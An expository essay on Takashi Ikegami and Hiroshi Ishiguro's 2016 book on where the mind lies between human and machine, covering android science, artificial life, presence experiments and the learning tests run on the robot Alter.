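# Between Human and Machine: Takashi Ikegami and Hiroshi Ishiguro's book on where the mind is

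## The book, its authors and the question it asks

*人間と機械のあいだ*, by Takashi Ikegami and Hiroshi Ishiguro, is a dialogue in Japanese between two scientists about a robot they had built together. The main title means "Between Human and Machine"; the subtitle, *Kokoro wa doko ni aru no ka*, asks where the mind is. Kodansha published the 252-page book for general readers in December 2016, priced at 1,300 yen. Its library class number, 114.2, is for philosophy. Ikegami works on artificial life, the study of life by building software, chemical systems or machines that behave like living things. Ishiguro builds androids, robots made to look and move like human beings.

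Their joint robot, Alter, has a human face and exposed machinery. The two laboratories showed it at a Tokyo science museum in 2016. Kodansha describes the book as a heated discussion of how the pair developed Alter and gave *seimeisei*, literally "life-ness", to bare machinery. The word doesn't specify whether the machine was meant to be alive or only to seem alive.

The description gives none of the book's arguments, so the two men's positions have to come from what each wrote and said elsewhere. Ishiguro set out his programme in a 2005 paper and several books, and was still explaining it in interviews as recently as Nautilus' *How Human Is Human?* (2026). Ikegami's sources are research papers, slides from his talks, and later articles such as *生命理論としての認知科学* (2021) ("Cognitive Science as a Theory of Life"). That article contrasts ordinary neural networks, which represent an object in compressed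 form, with living systems, which in his view experience the object without compressing it.

### Ikegami and artificial life

Ikegami, born in Nagano Prefecture in 1961, trained as a physicist. According to the programme note for the International House of Japan's *What Is Life?*, one of his public talks, he took his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 1989, worked at Kyoto and Kobe, returned to Tokyo as an associate professor in 1994 and became a professor there in 2007. The title of his 2007 book, *Ugoki ga Seimei wo Tsukuru* ("Movement Makes Life"), is also its thesis. By then he had a second career in art. He made the installation *Filmachine* with the composer Keiichiro Shibuya in 2006, and *Mind Time Machine* followed in 2010, so a robot in a museum was not a big change from his earlier work.

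A few months after the book came out, the anthropologist Jannik Friberg Lindegaard began about seven months of fieldwork in Ikegami's laboratory. In *Parallax Machines*, Lindegaard (2020) quotes the laboratory's own account of its history, which has three eras. In the first, its members simulated the evolution of genetic codes, mutation rates and cooperation. In the second, they turned to cognition and studied how systems interact when each has a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own past states back into itself, and often a body. In the third, which was under way when Alter appeared, they aimed to construct "artificial life in the real world" using chemical experiments, the internet and artworks. Lindegaard also describes a charismatic leader holding the group together, and the beliefs he reports as the laboratory's are largely Ikegami's.

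Artificial life became a field at the end of the twentieth century, when researchers from computer science, physics, biology and several other disciplines decided they would learn more about life by constructing it than by conventional experiment. Biologists study living things by taking them apart, while artificial life researchers start with simple ingredients and rules, let them interact, and see whether anything emerges that behaves like an organism.

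A chemical model in the slides of one of his talks, Ikegami's *ALTER3*, makes the method concrete. It starts from two reactions, known as the Gray-Scott model:

U + 2V → 3V
V → P

U is food. Two molecules of V turn one molecule of U into a third V, so V multiplies wherever there is already some V and food to go with it. Meanwhile V decays into an inert product, P. When the chemicals also diffuse across a surface, these two rules are enough to produce spots that grow and divide somewhat as cells do. In a paper of 2014 on movement at the origin of life, Tom Froese, Nathaniel Virgo and Ikegami added a third substance, W, which feeds on V exactly as V feeds on U:

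V + 2W → 3W
W → P

The division emerges from the interaction and isn't written into any of these equations. Artificial life researchers look for this kind of result. Ikegami had done similar work with real chemicals. In 2010 he and Martin Hanczyc published a study of oil droplets that propel themselves through alkaline water, and they proposed the droplets as a chemical basis for "minimal cognition".

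How much this teaches about life depends on how one defines life. A droplet that moves by itself has one property of organisms but lacks others, such as genes. A biologist can say that Hanczyc and Ikegami have only imitated one sign of life. According to Lindegaard, Ikegami answers that the biologist's definition is too narrow because biologists drew it from the one kind of life they know. The laboratory's slogan is "artificial life is larger than biological life". This is a reasonable point, since a definition that fits only terrestrial cells would rule out other kinds of life in advance. But if researchers may widen the concept of life to include what they have built, building it no longer tests anything, so they need a criterion that a construction could fail. The laboratory's account names candidates, including autonomy, sustainability and the capacity to evolve, each of which a given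 machine could turn out to lack.

### Ishiguro and android science

Ishiguro, born in Shiga Prefecture in 1963, was by 2016 a distinguished professor at Osaka University and probably the most famous roboticist in Japan. Much of his fame came from Geminoid HI-1, an android double of himself that dates from 2006, as Poulton notes in *Review—How Human is Human?* (2021). When Ishiguro lectured in Tokyo in November 2015, a year before the book, the International House of Japan advertised the talk in *Android and Robot Society* (2015) with the prospect of a society shared by people and robots, and with the question of what people can learn from robots.

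That question is the core of android science, Ishiguro's programme of building androids to learn what people respond to as human. He presented it at a meeting of the Cognitive Science Society in 2005 and published a book on it in 2007, whose subtitle describes robot research as a way of knowing human beings. The reasoning is roughly that a psychologist studying what makes one person feel another's presence cannot remove someone's gaze while keeping the voice, but the builder of an android can add or withhold one feature at a time. The builder can change the skin, for instance, or the small movements of someone sitting still, and observe whether people treat the machine differently. If they do, that feature probably plays a part in how human beings recognise each other.

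In *How Human Is Human?*, Ishiguro (2020) also describes a practical purpose for his androids, as new tools for interaction and communication, in contrast to industrial robots. Yuji Sone, a performance scholar who has written on Ishiguro's work for the stage, instead emphasizes their role as reflexive tools. Sone argues in *Robot double* that Ishiguro builds them to investigate human identity, and that the object of study is ultimately the person looking at them.

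A finding in android science is therefore a finding about people. If an android won over everyone who met it, its builder would have identified the cues that matter, but would know no more than before about whether the machine felt anything. The subtitle of Ishiguro's 2009 book *What Is a Robot?*, "a mirror that reflects the human *kokoro*", suggests that he saw this early on.

### What the title asks

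*Aida*, the "between" of the title, means both a gap in space or time and the relation between two things. Its character, 間, is also the second character of *ningen*, the ordinary Japanese word for a human being. The title can therefore mean the distance from human to machine, a scale on which one might place Alter somewhere between the two. It can equally mean what happens between a human and a machine when they meet.

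*Kokoro* is harder to put into English because it takes in mind, heart and feeling together. An English speaker who asks whether a machine has a mind is probably thinking of intelligence, and one who asks whether it has a heart is thinking of something else, but a Japanese speaker can ask about *kokoro* without choosing between them. A few years after the book came out, the question was familiar enough that Toru Nishigaki, an information scholar and former computer engineer, called it commonplace. Nishigaki (2019), in *人間が神になる未来を阻止しよう* ("Let Us Prevent a Future in Which Humans Become Gods"), begins by asking whether a *kokoro* can dwell in a machine and ties this to the older question of whether humans can become gods. In a short English text, *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era*, he explains that the answer depends on which of the word's many sides one picks. He picks accountability, which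 a machine might lack entirely even if it did very well on the intellectual side. When an AI system gets a diagnosis wrong, someone must answer for it, and Nishigaki thinks that to say who, one must first look harder at what autonomy is.

Nishigaki asks whether a machine can have a *kokoro*, while Ikegami and Ishiguro ask in their subtitle where the *kokoro* is. The first question calls for a yes or no and assumes that a mind sits inside its owner. With the second, the mind could still be inside the machine, but it might also be in the person who watches the robot and reads feelings into its movements, or it might belong to the exchange between them and to neither alone. This last possibility is close to an idea in distributed cognition, a field Ishiguro drew on when he worked out android science. James Hollan, Edwin Hutchins and David Kirsh treat thinking there as spread across several people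 and the objects they use. For example, a ship's crew works out the ship's position with charts, instruments and spoken reports, and no one on board has the whole calculation in their head.

Ikegami has gone further, at least in his talks. His slides end with the message that "minds are contagious" and can pass by copying from a person to a robot and from one robot to another. This combines two claims that need separate evidence. An experimenter can measure whether people's ways of moving pass to a robot, but that a mind passes along with the movements is a much stronger claim. Asking "Where is the mind?" also presupposes that there is a *kokoro* somewhere in the scene. A sceptic can accept the question and answer that the mind is in the visitor, as it was before the visitor came in.

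The two published English translations of the title differ on the same point. Sone, who lists the book among the references of a 2018 article on Alter, gives it as "The Between Humans and Machines: Where is Kokoro?", which treats the between as a thing in its own right and leaves *kokoro* untranslated. The other translation, "The Kokoro Connecting Humans and Machines—Where Is It?", makes *kokoro* the link between the two sides. The Japanese does not require this reading, since the title and subtitle are separate phrases, but the book's subject suggests it.

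### Alive, lifelike, minded

Sone's *Android Corporeality, Transhuman Performance and the Japanese 'Mind'* (*Performance Research*, 2018) is the most useful scholarly response to the collaboration. Sone finds that the partners came to Alter with different questions. Ishiguro asked "What is the human?" and Ikegami asked "What is natural life?" Neither is the question in the book's subtitle, and it helps to separate three questions that a visitor standing in front of Alter could have.

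One question is whether the thing is alive. This concerns the system itself, whoever is watching, and answering it requires a criterion of life, of the kind artificial life researchers argue over. Another question is whether the thing seems alive, which is called lifelikeness, and the evidence for it is what observers say and do. A third is whether the thing has a mind. This differs from the attribution of mind, in which an observer treats the thing as though it had thoughts or feelings.

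Being alive, seeming alive and having a mind do not always go together. A seed in a packet is alive but does not look it, and on most views it has no mind. An oil droplet that steers across a dish looks alive to many people, but few biologists would say that it is. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could have a mind without being alive. Functionalists see no obstacle, because they hold that a mental state consists in its causal role and not in the material that plays it. Others think that a mind grows out of an organism's need to keep itself going, and on that view a machine without such a need has no mind, however well it talks.

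Ikegami leans towards the second camp. His laboratory counts enaction, the idea that cognition arises from a body actively interacting with its surroundings, among the basic concepts of artificial life, and in his slides he defines the field as an attempt at "a theory of the brain and evolution". For him, a good explanation of life would also explain most of the mind. Ishiguro's mirror instead connects the mind with the impression of one, because an android lets him study how people come to treat it as having a mind.

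Sone examines how the designers of Alter's 2016 showing used theatrical techniques to create a sense of agency between the autonomous and the programmed, and argues that the staging contributed to the robot's agency. If Sone is right, a visitor who left the museum convinced that Alter was alive had responded to the presentation as well as the machine. To attribute that impression to the robot's internal workings, a researcher would have to change them while keeping the staging the same.

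## Ishiguro's androids and the mind that observers attribute

### Copying a person

Ishiguro bases his androids on particular people. The first was a copy of his four-year-old daughter, and it moved jerkily because it had too few actuators, the devices that move a robot's body. The next, Repliee, was a copy of the television newscaster Ayako Fujii. Working with Kokoro, a Tokyo robot maker, he took moulds of her body, covered a metal skeleton with polyurethane and five millimetres of coloured silicone, and fitted 42 quiet, air-driven actuators. Repliee could not walk because its air came from a compressor the size of a refrigerator. But according to Scientific American's *Android Science*, visitors to the 2005 World Exposition in Aichi who saw it from several metres away could hardly tell it from a woman in her thirties for the first few seconds.

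Android science uses the copy only as apparatus for comparisons that vary one feature at a time. In one test, Ishiguro asked participants to name the colour of a cloth behind a curtain, which opened for two seconds. He did not tell them that Repliee was behind it too, either motionless or making the tiny movements that people make without noticing. When the android kept still, 70 per cent of participants realised that they had seen a robot, compared with 30 per cent when it moved slightly. If nothing else differed, these movements are part of what people take to be human.

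Scientific American does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to know how precise the percentages are. A two-second glimpse, with the viewer's attention on a cloth, mostly tests what people fail to notice. Ishiguro did not claim that it showed more than that. He thought an android might confuse someone for two seconds or ten, but never for a whole day.

He and his colleagues also looked for a measure that would work in conversation. People often look away when they pause to think, and participants did this with Repliee as well as with human partners. The researchers proposed this breaking of eye contact as a sign of how human an android seems. It has an advantage over a questionnaire, because someone who knows that Repliee is a machine may still look away from it. But in 2009 Ishiguro and three co-authors acknowledged that the gaze studies had not yet produced reliable conclusions.

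### The Geminoid

Geminoid HI-1, Ishiguro's robot double, has 50 actuators and a human operator. The operator sits elsewhere, watches the scene on monitors and speaks through the robot, while a computer moves its lips to match the voice and adds breathing and blinking. Using an operator made long conversations possible, which no program could sustain in 2006. It also made new experiments possible, because researchers could change the operator without changing the body, or change what passes between the operator and the robot.

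Operators reacted as strongly as visitors. In a passage that the *Asian Review of Books* quotes, Ishiguro writes that after a while the operator starts to feel that the Geminoid is "your own body", and the people talking to it start to treat it as the operator. Poulton adds that operators physically feel it when someone touches the android. Ishiguro lost weight and had cosmetic surgery to keep looking like his copy.

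A visitor who talks to a Geminoid is right that there is a mind in the conversation, but wrong to place it in the android, because it is the human operator's. Ishiguro told Nautilus in 2026 that a large language model now lets the android speak as he does, that it has become "more clever than me", and that his students like talking to it. The students may behave much as earlier visitors did, although the android no longer has an operator.

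### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as they become more human-like, until a near-perfect likeness suddenly repels them. He called this drop in affinity the uncanny valley. It matters for Ishiguro's method because, if Mori is right, people's reactions to an android might reflect a general revulsion at robots that look almost human, whatever feature the experimenter changed.

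Ishiguro gives a more specific explanation in an interview, *The Blurring of the Boundaries between Humans and Robots* (Jiang, Cheng and Ishiguro, 2022). He says that people recognise a human being through several channels at once, such as appearance, speech and movement, and feel uncomfortable as soon as one doesn't match the others. The unease would then be useful to the builder as a sign that some channel needs work. He also says that his androids have already crossed the uncanny valley in limited situations. His example is ERICA, an android that he thinks is not uncanny at all as long as it only has to talk.

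*My Robotic Doppelgänger* (Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues, 2009), which Ishiguro co-authored, directly tested Mori's idea. Thirty-two Japanese students each met Ishiguro, his Geminoid, and the Geminoid wearing a visor with lights, intended to make it look less human. Each time, the student sat a metre away and answered one easy question, such as "What is your age?" For half the students, Ishiguro and the robot shifted and looked around as people do in conversation, while for the rest they stared straight ahead, only blinking and moving their lips. The students rated Ishiguro as clearly more human-like than either version of the robot (F(2,60) = 19.9, p < 0.001), but did not like him significantly more (p = 0.54).

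This is evidence against Mori, but weaker evidence than Bartneck and colleagues suggest when they write that the students liked the androids just as much as the original. With 32 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The researchers also suggest another explanation, that a student may have found the man likeable for a man and the robot likeable for a robot.

In the test of movement, staring made Ishiguro seem less human-like but did not change the robot's rating. In the curtain experiment, by contrast, a little movement had more than halved the share of people who noticed a machine. Bartneck and colleagues suggest that the students did not expect the robot to follow human manners, such as looking away while someone is speaking. A cue may therefore matter much more while people are still deciding what they are looking at than after they know.

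Their human-likeness score combined five ratings, one of which ran from "unconscious" to "conscious" and another from "artificial" to "lifelike". The ratings agreed closely, so these students apparently didn't distinguish much between lifelikeness and consciousness. But because the score combines the two, the experiment cannot show what would change one without the other.

### Taking the person away

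From October 2010 to March 2015, Ishiguro led a project that took the opposite approach, seeking to find how little of a human form a device needs to convey that someone is there. Its members explain in their final report that people who sense an object's presence usually feel or smell it as well as see it. They therefore hypothesised that a device must express humanness through at least two senses before its user really feels a person's presence.

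They built three devices, each simpler than an android. The Telenoid is the size of a small child, with a simplified face and body, and a remote operator speaks and moves through it. The Elfoid is small enough to hold like a phone, has soft skin, and could be a man or a woman, young or old. The Hugvie is a cushion in roughly human shape with a pocket for a phone, so it offers only a voice and something to hug. Someone who hears a friend's voice from one of these devices can picture the friend in it, because the neutral body does not conflict with that picture. When the speaker is a stranger, the researchers think, people fill the gaps with something pleasant. Alter's bare machinery also leaves the viewer much to fill in. In a related experiment, people found it hard to see a torso alone as a person, but much easier once it had a head, even without arms or legs.

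One of the project's experiments compared six ways of talking to someone: by voice alone, through an animated figure on a screen, by video, through a motionless Telenoid, through a moving Telenoid, and face to face. Seeing movement, seeing the person's real appearance, and having a physical body in the room each added to participants' sense of the other person's presence. The moving Telenoid did about as well as video, although it hid the speaker's appearance.

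Each added channel helped, but this does not establish that two senses are the minimum. The researchers would need evidence that one sense is not enough, and a voice on the telephone already gives most people some feeling that someone is there. The Hugvie comes closer to a test because it offers a voice and a touch but very little to look at. In an experiment that compared it with an ordinary mobile phone, cortisol, a stress hormone, fell significantly in the blood and saliva of people who talked through a Hugvie. The project's members treat this as a possible bodily measure of presence. A simpler explanation is that people relax when they hug something soft, and a comparison with a phone cannot rule that out.

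Another of the project's experiments bears more directly on where the mind is. Participants talked to a microphone and to a Telenoid, while a program answered with nods and a recorded "hai" ("yes"). The researchers told one group that a person in another room was listening, then told them after a first round of talking that the next round would be automatic. The other group did only the automatic round. Both groups then answered the same questions about that round, in which the machine had behaved identically for everyone. The group that had earlier believed in a listener found talking to the Telenoid more like a face-to-face conversation than talking to the microphone. The other group found no difference between the two. People's earlier beliefs about the machine changed how human it seemed, even after they knew that nobody was there.

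The devices had mixed success outside the laboratory. Older people liked the Telenoid, and care homes in Japan and Denmark tried it, but Poulton remarks that only Ishiguro and his staff carry an Elfoid in their pockets.

### The argument for attribution

Ishiguro has not set out a formal argument that mind is something observers attribute. Put together from his interviews and lectures, it runs roughly as follows:

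1. Nobody has a scientific definition of a human being, or of emotion or autonomy, that could be used to test a candidate.
2. People nevertheless recognise one another as human all the time, from appearance, voice, movement and touch.
3. A machine can give the same signs, and people then respond to it much as they would to a person.
4. People have no other test of one another's minds.
5. Therefore, a thing has a mind if the people around it treat it as having one.

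He returns most often to the lack of a definition, and in 2026 he gave Nautilus this as his reason for calling the Turing test "meaningless". In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if people cannot tell from a typed conversation that it is a machine. The claim about recognition appears in Ishiguro's 2019 slides, where he writes that human beings have brains that recognise human beings. He supports the claim about machines with his experiments and with the androids he made of the comic storyteller Katsura Beichō and the television personality Matsuko Deluxe. In a lecture that Fujitsu published, he said that everyone notices at first that these are robots, but that it no longer matters to them once the story or the conversation draws them in. He does not state the premise that people have no other test.

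The conclusion has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that observers' reactions to outward signs are the only evidence anyone has about other minds, and the premises support that fairly well. The strong reading is that having a mind is just being treated as having one. The premises do not support this, because there can be a fact about whether something has a mind even if no one can define what a mind is. People could tell water from other clear liquids, and sometimes made mistakes, long before chemists could define it.

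The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad presses this point against Turing, arguing that we can observe what a machine does, but thinking is an internal state that a test of behavior does not directly measure. Harnad (2003), in *Can a Machine Be Conscious?*, adds that even if machines that passed such a test did feel, we could learn how they passed it but never how or why they felt. Poulton makes a similar complaint about Ishiguro's work, that "simulation isn't identity". In the nodding Telenoid experiment, the participants who thought a person was listening were mistaken, and the researchers designed the experiment around that mistake. If having a mind were only a matter of others attributing one, those participants could not have been mistaken.

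The usual reply is that we judge other people by the same signs. Almost everyone believes that other people have feelings, though no one has observed another person's feelings directly. The philosopher Paul Schweizer, in *Could There be a Turing Test for Qualia?*, traces this reply to Turing, who asked for no more evidence from a machine than people accept from one another. Schweizer thinks typed conversation is far too weak a test and that a machine should have to match people's bodily abilities as well as their language. Ishiguro agrees about typed conversation because people also communicate by gesture and eye contact.

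This reply describes what people do well, but it is weaker as a justification. Nobody examines a stranger's brain before assuming the stranger has a mind. But I know that other people have bodies, brains and histories of the same kind as mine, which gives me a reason to trust their signs of a mind that I lack with an android. Ishiguro's group also gave Repliee its small movements because they make observers respond as they would to a person, so those movements are poor evidence that Repliee has a mind.

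The strong reading has another problem. An article in the magazine of the Japanese Psychological Association points out that people tend to judge members of other groups as less human than members of their own. If minds depended on attribution, the victims of such judgements would really have less of a mind, which few people would accept.

### "Humans will become robots"

Ishiguro reasons in a similar way that nobody can say exactly where the boundary between humans and machines lies, because nobody can define a human being. Still, he offers a formula, *Animal plus technology equals human*, which became the title of a BBC interview clip. In the interview with Jiang and colleagues, he supports it with the examples of vaccines, artificial limbs and cars. In his view, the boundary was blurred from the start because people have always extended themselves with technology, and he welcomes further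 blurring. He expects people to accept more expressive and autonomous robots as a new species and to give them at least a right not to be destroyed.

The German philosopher Markus Gabriel, who met Ishiguro for a Japanese television programme in 2018, called humanoid robots a threat to the definition of the human. Ishiguro answers that he has yet to see such a definition and might accept one if it were scientific. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to have a scientific definition. It is weaker against someone who uses "human" to mean an ideal that people try to live up to, because science could not supply such an ideal.

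In August 2026 the Tokyo museum MoN Takanawa published a conversation between Ishiguro and a musician, Kitagawa, in which Ishiguro puts the idea more boldly, saying that "humans will become robots". He argues that humans can evolve through genes and through technology, and that technology expands their abilities far more. He says a body made of protein lasts 150 years at most, which is too short for a species that wants to be active in space, so people will exchange it for something more durable. Life began in non-living matter and, he suggests, may be trying to return to it. He calls this a hypothesis. The argument is weakest where it moves from using technology to replacing the whole body with it, because using cars and vaccines doesn't make a person's body any less biological. Biologists would also object to the idea that life has a goal.

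In the same conversation he discusses a scene from his pavilion, *The Future of Life*, in which a granddaughter wants her grandmother to live on as an android. He says an android becomes human only when human beings want it to be one, and that this recognition has to come from society, as human rights do. This is the attribution view with a whole society in place of the single observer. It is plausible for legal and social standing, which a society can grant, but society's recognition would not settle whether the android grandmother felt anything.

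Ishiguro's basic position has changed little since 2016. In a February 2014 column for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, he already argued that technology replaces human abilities with machines, so the machines around us become more human as it advances. His emphasis has since shifted from machines becoming like people to people becoming machines. His robots have changed more. In February 2017, two months after the book came out, he began a project to create an android that would converse by itself and learn from its fans, according to TJF's *What Is It to Be Human?*. His own android double now speaks using a language model. His standard for an android has also changed. In the curtain test, an android had to pass as human for two seconds, while the android grandmother's family would know she was an android and would have to want her anyway.

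## Ikegami's artificial life and the robot Alter

### Movement that serves no purpose

Ishiguro gave Repliee small movements because people expect to see them in a person. Ikegami wanted to know why living things make such movements at all. His conference paper *自律運動からみる自然知性* (2008) ("Natural Intelligence Seen from Autonomous Movement") starts from the fact that animals wander, fidget and play for no evident reason. Engineers treat this kind of fluctuation as a fault. A vending machine that sometimes delivers the wrong drink is broken, and designers of aircraft controls suppress noise as far as they can. Ikegami thinks that in nature the fluctuation comes first, and now and then part of it settles into a pattern with an obvious use, such as stopping to feed.

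His evidence comes from houseflies, which his group kept in a flat acrylic case about 50 centimetres wide with a few drops of sugar water and filmed from above. When a particle drifts at random, the variance of its position grows in proportion to time. The flies' variance grew roughly as time to the power 1.5, so over a period four times as long it became eight times as large. The flies moved like this even without sugar water, and Ikegami concludes that something inside a fly generates irregular movement regardless of its surroundings. The flies' movement without sugar water supports this conclusion better than the exponent does, since any animal that tends to keep going in one direction for a while will spread out faster than a drifting particle.

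He then tried to build the same thing. He gave a simulated robot an internal network that could become chaotic, and found that the network's state determined whether the pattern on the floor affected the robot, so its movement was coupled to its surroundings only some of the time. Ikegami proposed that this intermittent coupling is a necessary condition for the autonomy of living things. His group also applied the idea to a real robot, Miuro, which carried an iPod on its head and changed its dance as the music played.

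In Felix's interview *Life, Love and Robots* (2019), Ikegami said that lifelike autonomy means interacting with the environment, and that performing random acts regardless of the environment does not count. He also said that life comes first and that intelligence may follow as a by-product.

Ikegami separates artificial life from AI by that order of priority, and he held the same view in 2016, the year of Alter and the book. *Towards a principle of an Alifying Society* (2016) illustrates it with Doraemon, the robot cat of a famous manga, who has a pocket full of gadgets. Someone who had only the gadgets would struggle to pick the right one without Doraemon's knowledge of the situation and shared experiences with the people in it. Ikegami writes that people do not make friends with someone for being clever, but become friends first and find out afterwards what each can do for the other. He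 therefore calls an AI that is merely clever a side effect of artificial life.

The same paper presents his view that an explosive flow of information through a system makes it lifelike. He had organised conference sessions on these "massive data flows" for five years. The theory is still loose because it doesn't specify what kind of flow matters or how much is needed. Plenty of data flows through a telephone exchange, for example, but hardly anyone would call one lifelike. Alter was partly an attempt to answer these questions by building a robot.

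### The oil droplets

In his essay *人工生命が目指すもの* ("What Artificial Life Aims At"), Ikegami raises an obvious objection to simulated animals. An artificial ant that seems exactly like an ant moves the way people would describe an ant if asked. Biologists reply that the real animal is far more complex and interesting, and everyone watching the screen privately agrees. Ikegami attributes the difficulty to trying to study something that has no definition, which is also Ishiguro's starting point.

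His oil droplets avoid part of this objection because they are real chemistry and nobody modelled them on an animal. In *Chemical Robot*, Ikegami (2010) explains that he wanted such a system because most researchers have studied life's structure, although movement is one of life's most obvious features. Even the theory of autopoiesis, which defines a living system as one that keeps producing its own parts and boundary, does not deal with movement directly. Roboticists study movement, but seldom how it could organise itself.

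In the 2008 paper, the oil droplet is mostly oleic anhydride with some nitrobenzene, and the water around it is strongly alkaline, with a pH above 10. Where the two meet, the anhydride reacts with water and becomes oleic acid, a soap-like substance that coats the droplet and keeps it stable. Differences in surface tension probably drive a current inside the droplet, which runs through the middle from back to front and returns along the inside of the surface. The droplet moves forward, and oleic acid gathers behind it in a tail. According to Scientific American's *Oil droplets mimic early life*, the current also carries fresh anhydride to the surface, so the movement helps supply the reaction that powers it.

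The reaction also changes the pH of the water nearby, and the resulting gradient sets the droplet's direction. Ikegami reports in *Homeodynamics, Shape and Motion dynamics in Self-Moving Oil Droplets* that an experimenter can override this gradient by imposing one from outside, and the droplet then travels towards the higher pH. Droplets a few hundred micrometres across swim, while one of several centimetres stays in place and jerks like a popping bean.

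Ikegami infers that a droplet acquires a kind of sense organ when it starts to move, because the same process that propels it makes it sensitive to its surroundings. His collaborator Hanczyc goes further and suggests that the droplet could count as a primitive form of life if the most basic requirement for life is avoiding chemical equilibrium. The droplet can keep moving as long as someone keeps adding fuel to the water.

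A sceptic would compare the droplet to a ball that "responds" to a slope, though the ball uses no fuel and its rolling does nothing to keep it rolling. Still, the droplet gains or loses nothing by where it goes. A bacterium that swims towards food uses what it finds to repair itself and divide, and the droplet does neither.

### A body from Osaka and a nervous system from Tokyo

Ishiguro's laboratory handled Alter's hardware and Ikegami's handled the software. The Japan Media Arts Festival, which later gave the robot a prize, describes a body with 42 air-driven actuators and a face of no clear age or sex that "could be anyone's". The robot was about 155 centimetres tall and could not leave its pedestal. Silicone covered the face and little else, and an opening in the skull showed the mechanism that produced the expressions. According to Lindegaard, the body began as an android copy of a well-known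 storyteller, and the team rebuilt it for experiments on movement.

Lana Sinapayen, a member of Ikegami's laboratory, told Lindegaard that one of Ishiguro's robots may pass for a person while it keeps still, but everyone sees a robot as soon as it moves. To fix this, the team wanted movement that would look natural even if it did not look human. They kept Alter's shape roughly human so that it could share the same bodily space as people, and made its face "neutral" so that nobody would judge it as a copy of someone.

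Alter's sensors were in five clear plastic cases at its feet, and its eyes and ears were only decorative. The festival says the sensors measured brightness and distance, while Nextgov's *This Exceedingly Creepy Robot Moves on its Own* (2016) lists proximity, humidity, noise and temperature. The sensor units passed readings among themselves, following rules that the team took from artificial chemistry, before sending them on.

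The readings then went to two programs. One was a central pattern generator, a set of linked oscillators modelled on the circuits in the spinal cord that produce the rhythm of walking. It needs no input, so Alter went on moving in an empty room. The other was a spiking neural network, a simulation whose units send brief pulses as nerve cells do. Lindegaard reports that the pattern generator took over when the sensors supplied little input, and that the network contributed more as the input increased. Together the programs produced a number from 1 to 255 for each joint's position. A control system developed for Ishiguro's androids turned the number into a movement by letting compressed air into the joint. A potentiometer on the joint measured its actual position and sent back a reading every 50 milliseconds.

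A synthesizer also turned Alter's movements into a wordless, droning voice based on a human one. Ikegami told Lindegaard that speaking Japanese or English would have made the robot "simply become an imitation of a human being".

Alter was autonomous in the sense that nobody operated it from another room, as someone had to with the early Geminoids, and nobody had scripted its gestures in advance. The slides for Ikegami's talk *Between Man and Machine* go further, saying that Alter uses "its own freewill" to interact with people. Lindegaard objects even to calling it autonomous, because two members of the laboratory, Itsuki Doi and Atsushi Masumori, wrote the programs that moved the robot and adjusted the programs' values as they watched it. That objection is too broad if it means that nothing with a designer can be autonomous. But it does count against free will, since everything described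 here would happen in the same way in a machine that chose nothing.

### Learning by stimulation avoidance

The network could also learn, by a process that Ikegami's group had worked out from experiments on living cells. The neuroscientists Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom grew nerve cells in a dish and showed that they could learn a desired response. *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) describes the cells as behaving "as if" they were avoiding stimulation. Marom and Shahaf explained the result by a principle that applied to the whole network, while Ikegami's group looked for the cause in single connections and called its explanation learning by stimulation avoidance.

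It depends on a timing rule described in *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents*. A connection from one neuron to another gets stronger if the first neuron fires up to 20 milliseconds before the second, and weaker if it fires up to 20 milliseconds after.

Suppose one neuron receives a signal from a sensor and another raises an arm. When a visitor comes close, the sensor neuron begins to fire. Shortly afterwards the arm neuron happens to fire too, and the arm goes up, which stops the signal. The connection between the neurons gets stronger because the sensor neuron fired just before the arm neuron, and with the signal stopped, no further pulse arrives to weaken it. The next time a visitor comes close, the arm is more likely to rise. If raising the arm turns the signal on instead, the sensor neuron fires just after the arm neuron, so the connection weakens and the movement becomes less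 likely.

The network thus learns to do whatever ends a stimulus and to avoid whatever starts one, although the program includes no such goal or reward. The designer still chooses what will end the stimulus, and so in practice chooses what the network will learn. Because the rule covers only a few milliseconds, an action and its result must come very close together. Linking events further apart would require an additional mechanism, such as short-term memory.

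Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017), in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, showed the effect in a simulated network of three neurons and then in one of a hundred. They obtained results like those of Shahaf and Marom, and used the rule to teach a simulated robot to avoid walls. The group had tried the method on Alter in public before the paper came out in February 2017.

### The tests at the museum

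Alter was on show from 30 July to 6 August 2016 at the Miraikan, Tokyo's National Museum of Emerging Science and Innovation. During that week Masumori and his colleagues ran two learning tests using only the spiking network, without the pattern generator or the sensor network's own dynamics. The results therefore apply to the spiking network, not to the whole robot that visitors saw the rest of the time.

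The network had 1,000 simulated neurons, each connected to all the others. Eighty per cent, close to the proportion in real brains, were excitatory, meaning they made other neurons more likely to fire. The rest were inhibitory and had the opposite effect. Only the connections between excitatory neurons could change, and a little random noise kept the network active even without input. The researchers picked 25 excitatory neurons at random to receive each sensor's signal. They picked another ten to drive each of the six axes in each arm, and the number of these firing at a given moment set the axis's position.

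In the first test, Alter had to learn to raise its hands to visitors. If *d* is the reading of a distance sensor at the robot's feet, the stimulus *e* was

e = d/2 if d ≥ 60
e = 0 if d < 60

A visitor who pushed the reading up to 80 caused a stimulus of 40, and one who left it at 50 caused none. Whenever Alter raised its hand, the stimulus stopped for 1.65 seconds. The researchers calculated a success rate by dividing the number of times a minute the hand passed a set height by the number of stimuli. The rate rose quickly in the first 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) and then stayed near 70 per cent.

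Alter raised its hands more often relative to the stimuli as the test went on. But the scoring did not check whether each raised hand was a response to a particular visitor, so an arm that went up more often regardless of who was there would also have scored better. A session in which the stimulus came and went independently of the arm's movements would have shown how much of the 70 per cent depended on learning.

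The second test concerned the robot's control of its own body. Compressed air is hard to regulate, so Alter's arms often missed the position that the computer had asked for. The researchers turned the size of the miss into a stimulus:

e = 30 |C − P| / 255

*C* is the commanded position and *P* the actual one, both on a scale from 0 to 255. If the computer sends an arm to 200 but the arm reaches only 115, the gap is 85 and the stimulus is 10. Success meant bringing *e* below 0.1, which requires a gap of less than one unit. The success rate climbed slowly and ended near 75 per cent.

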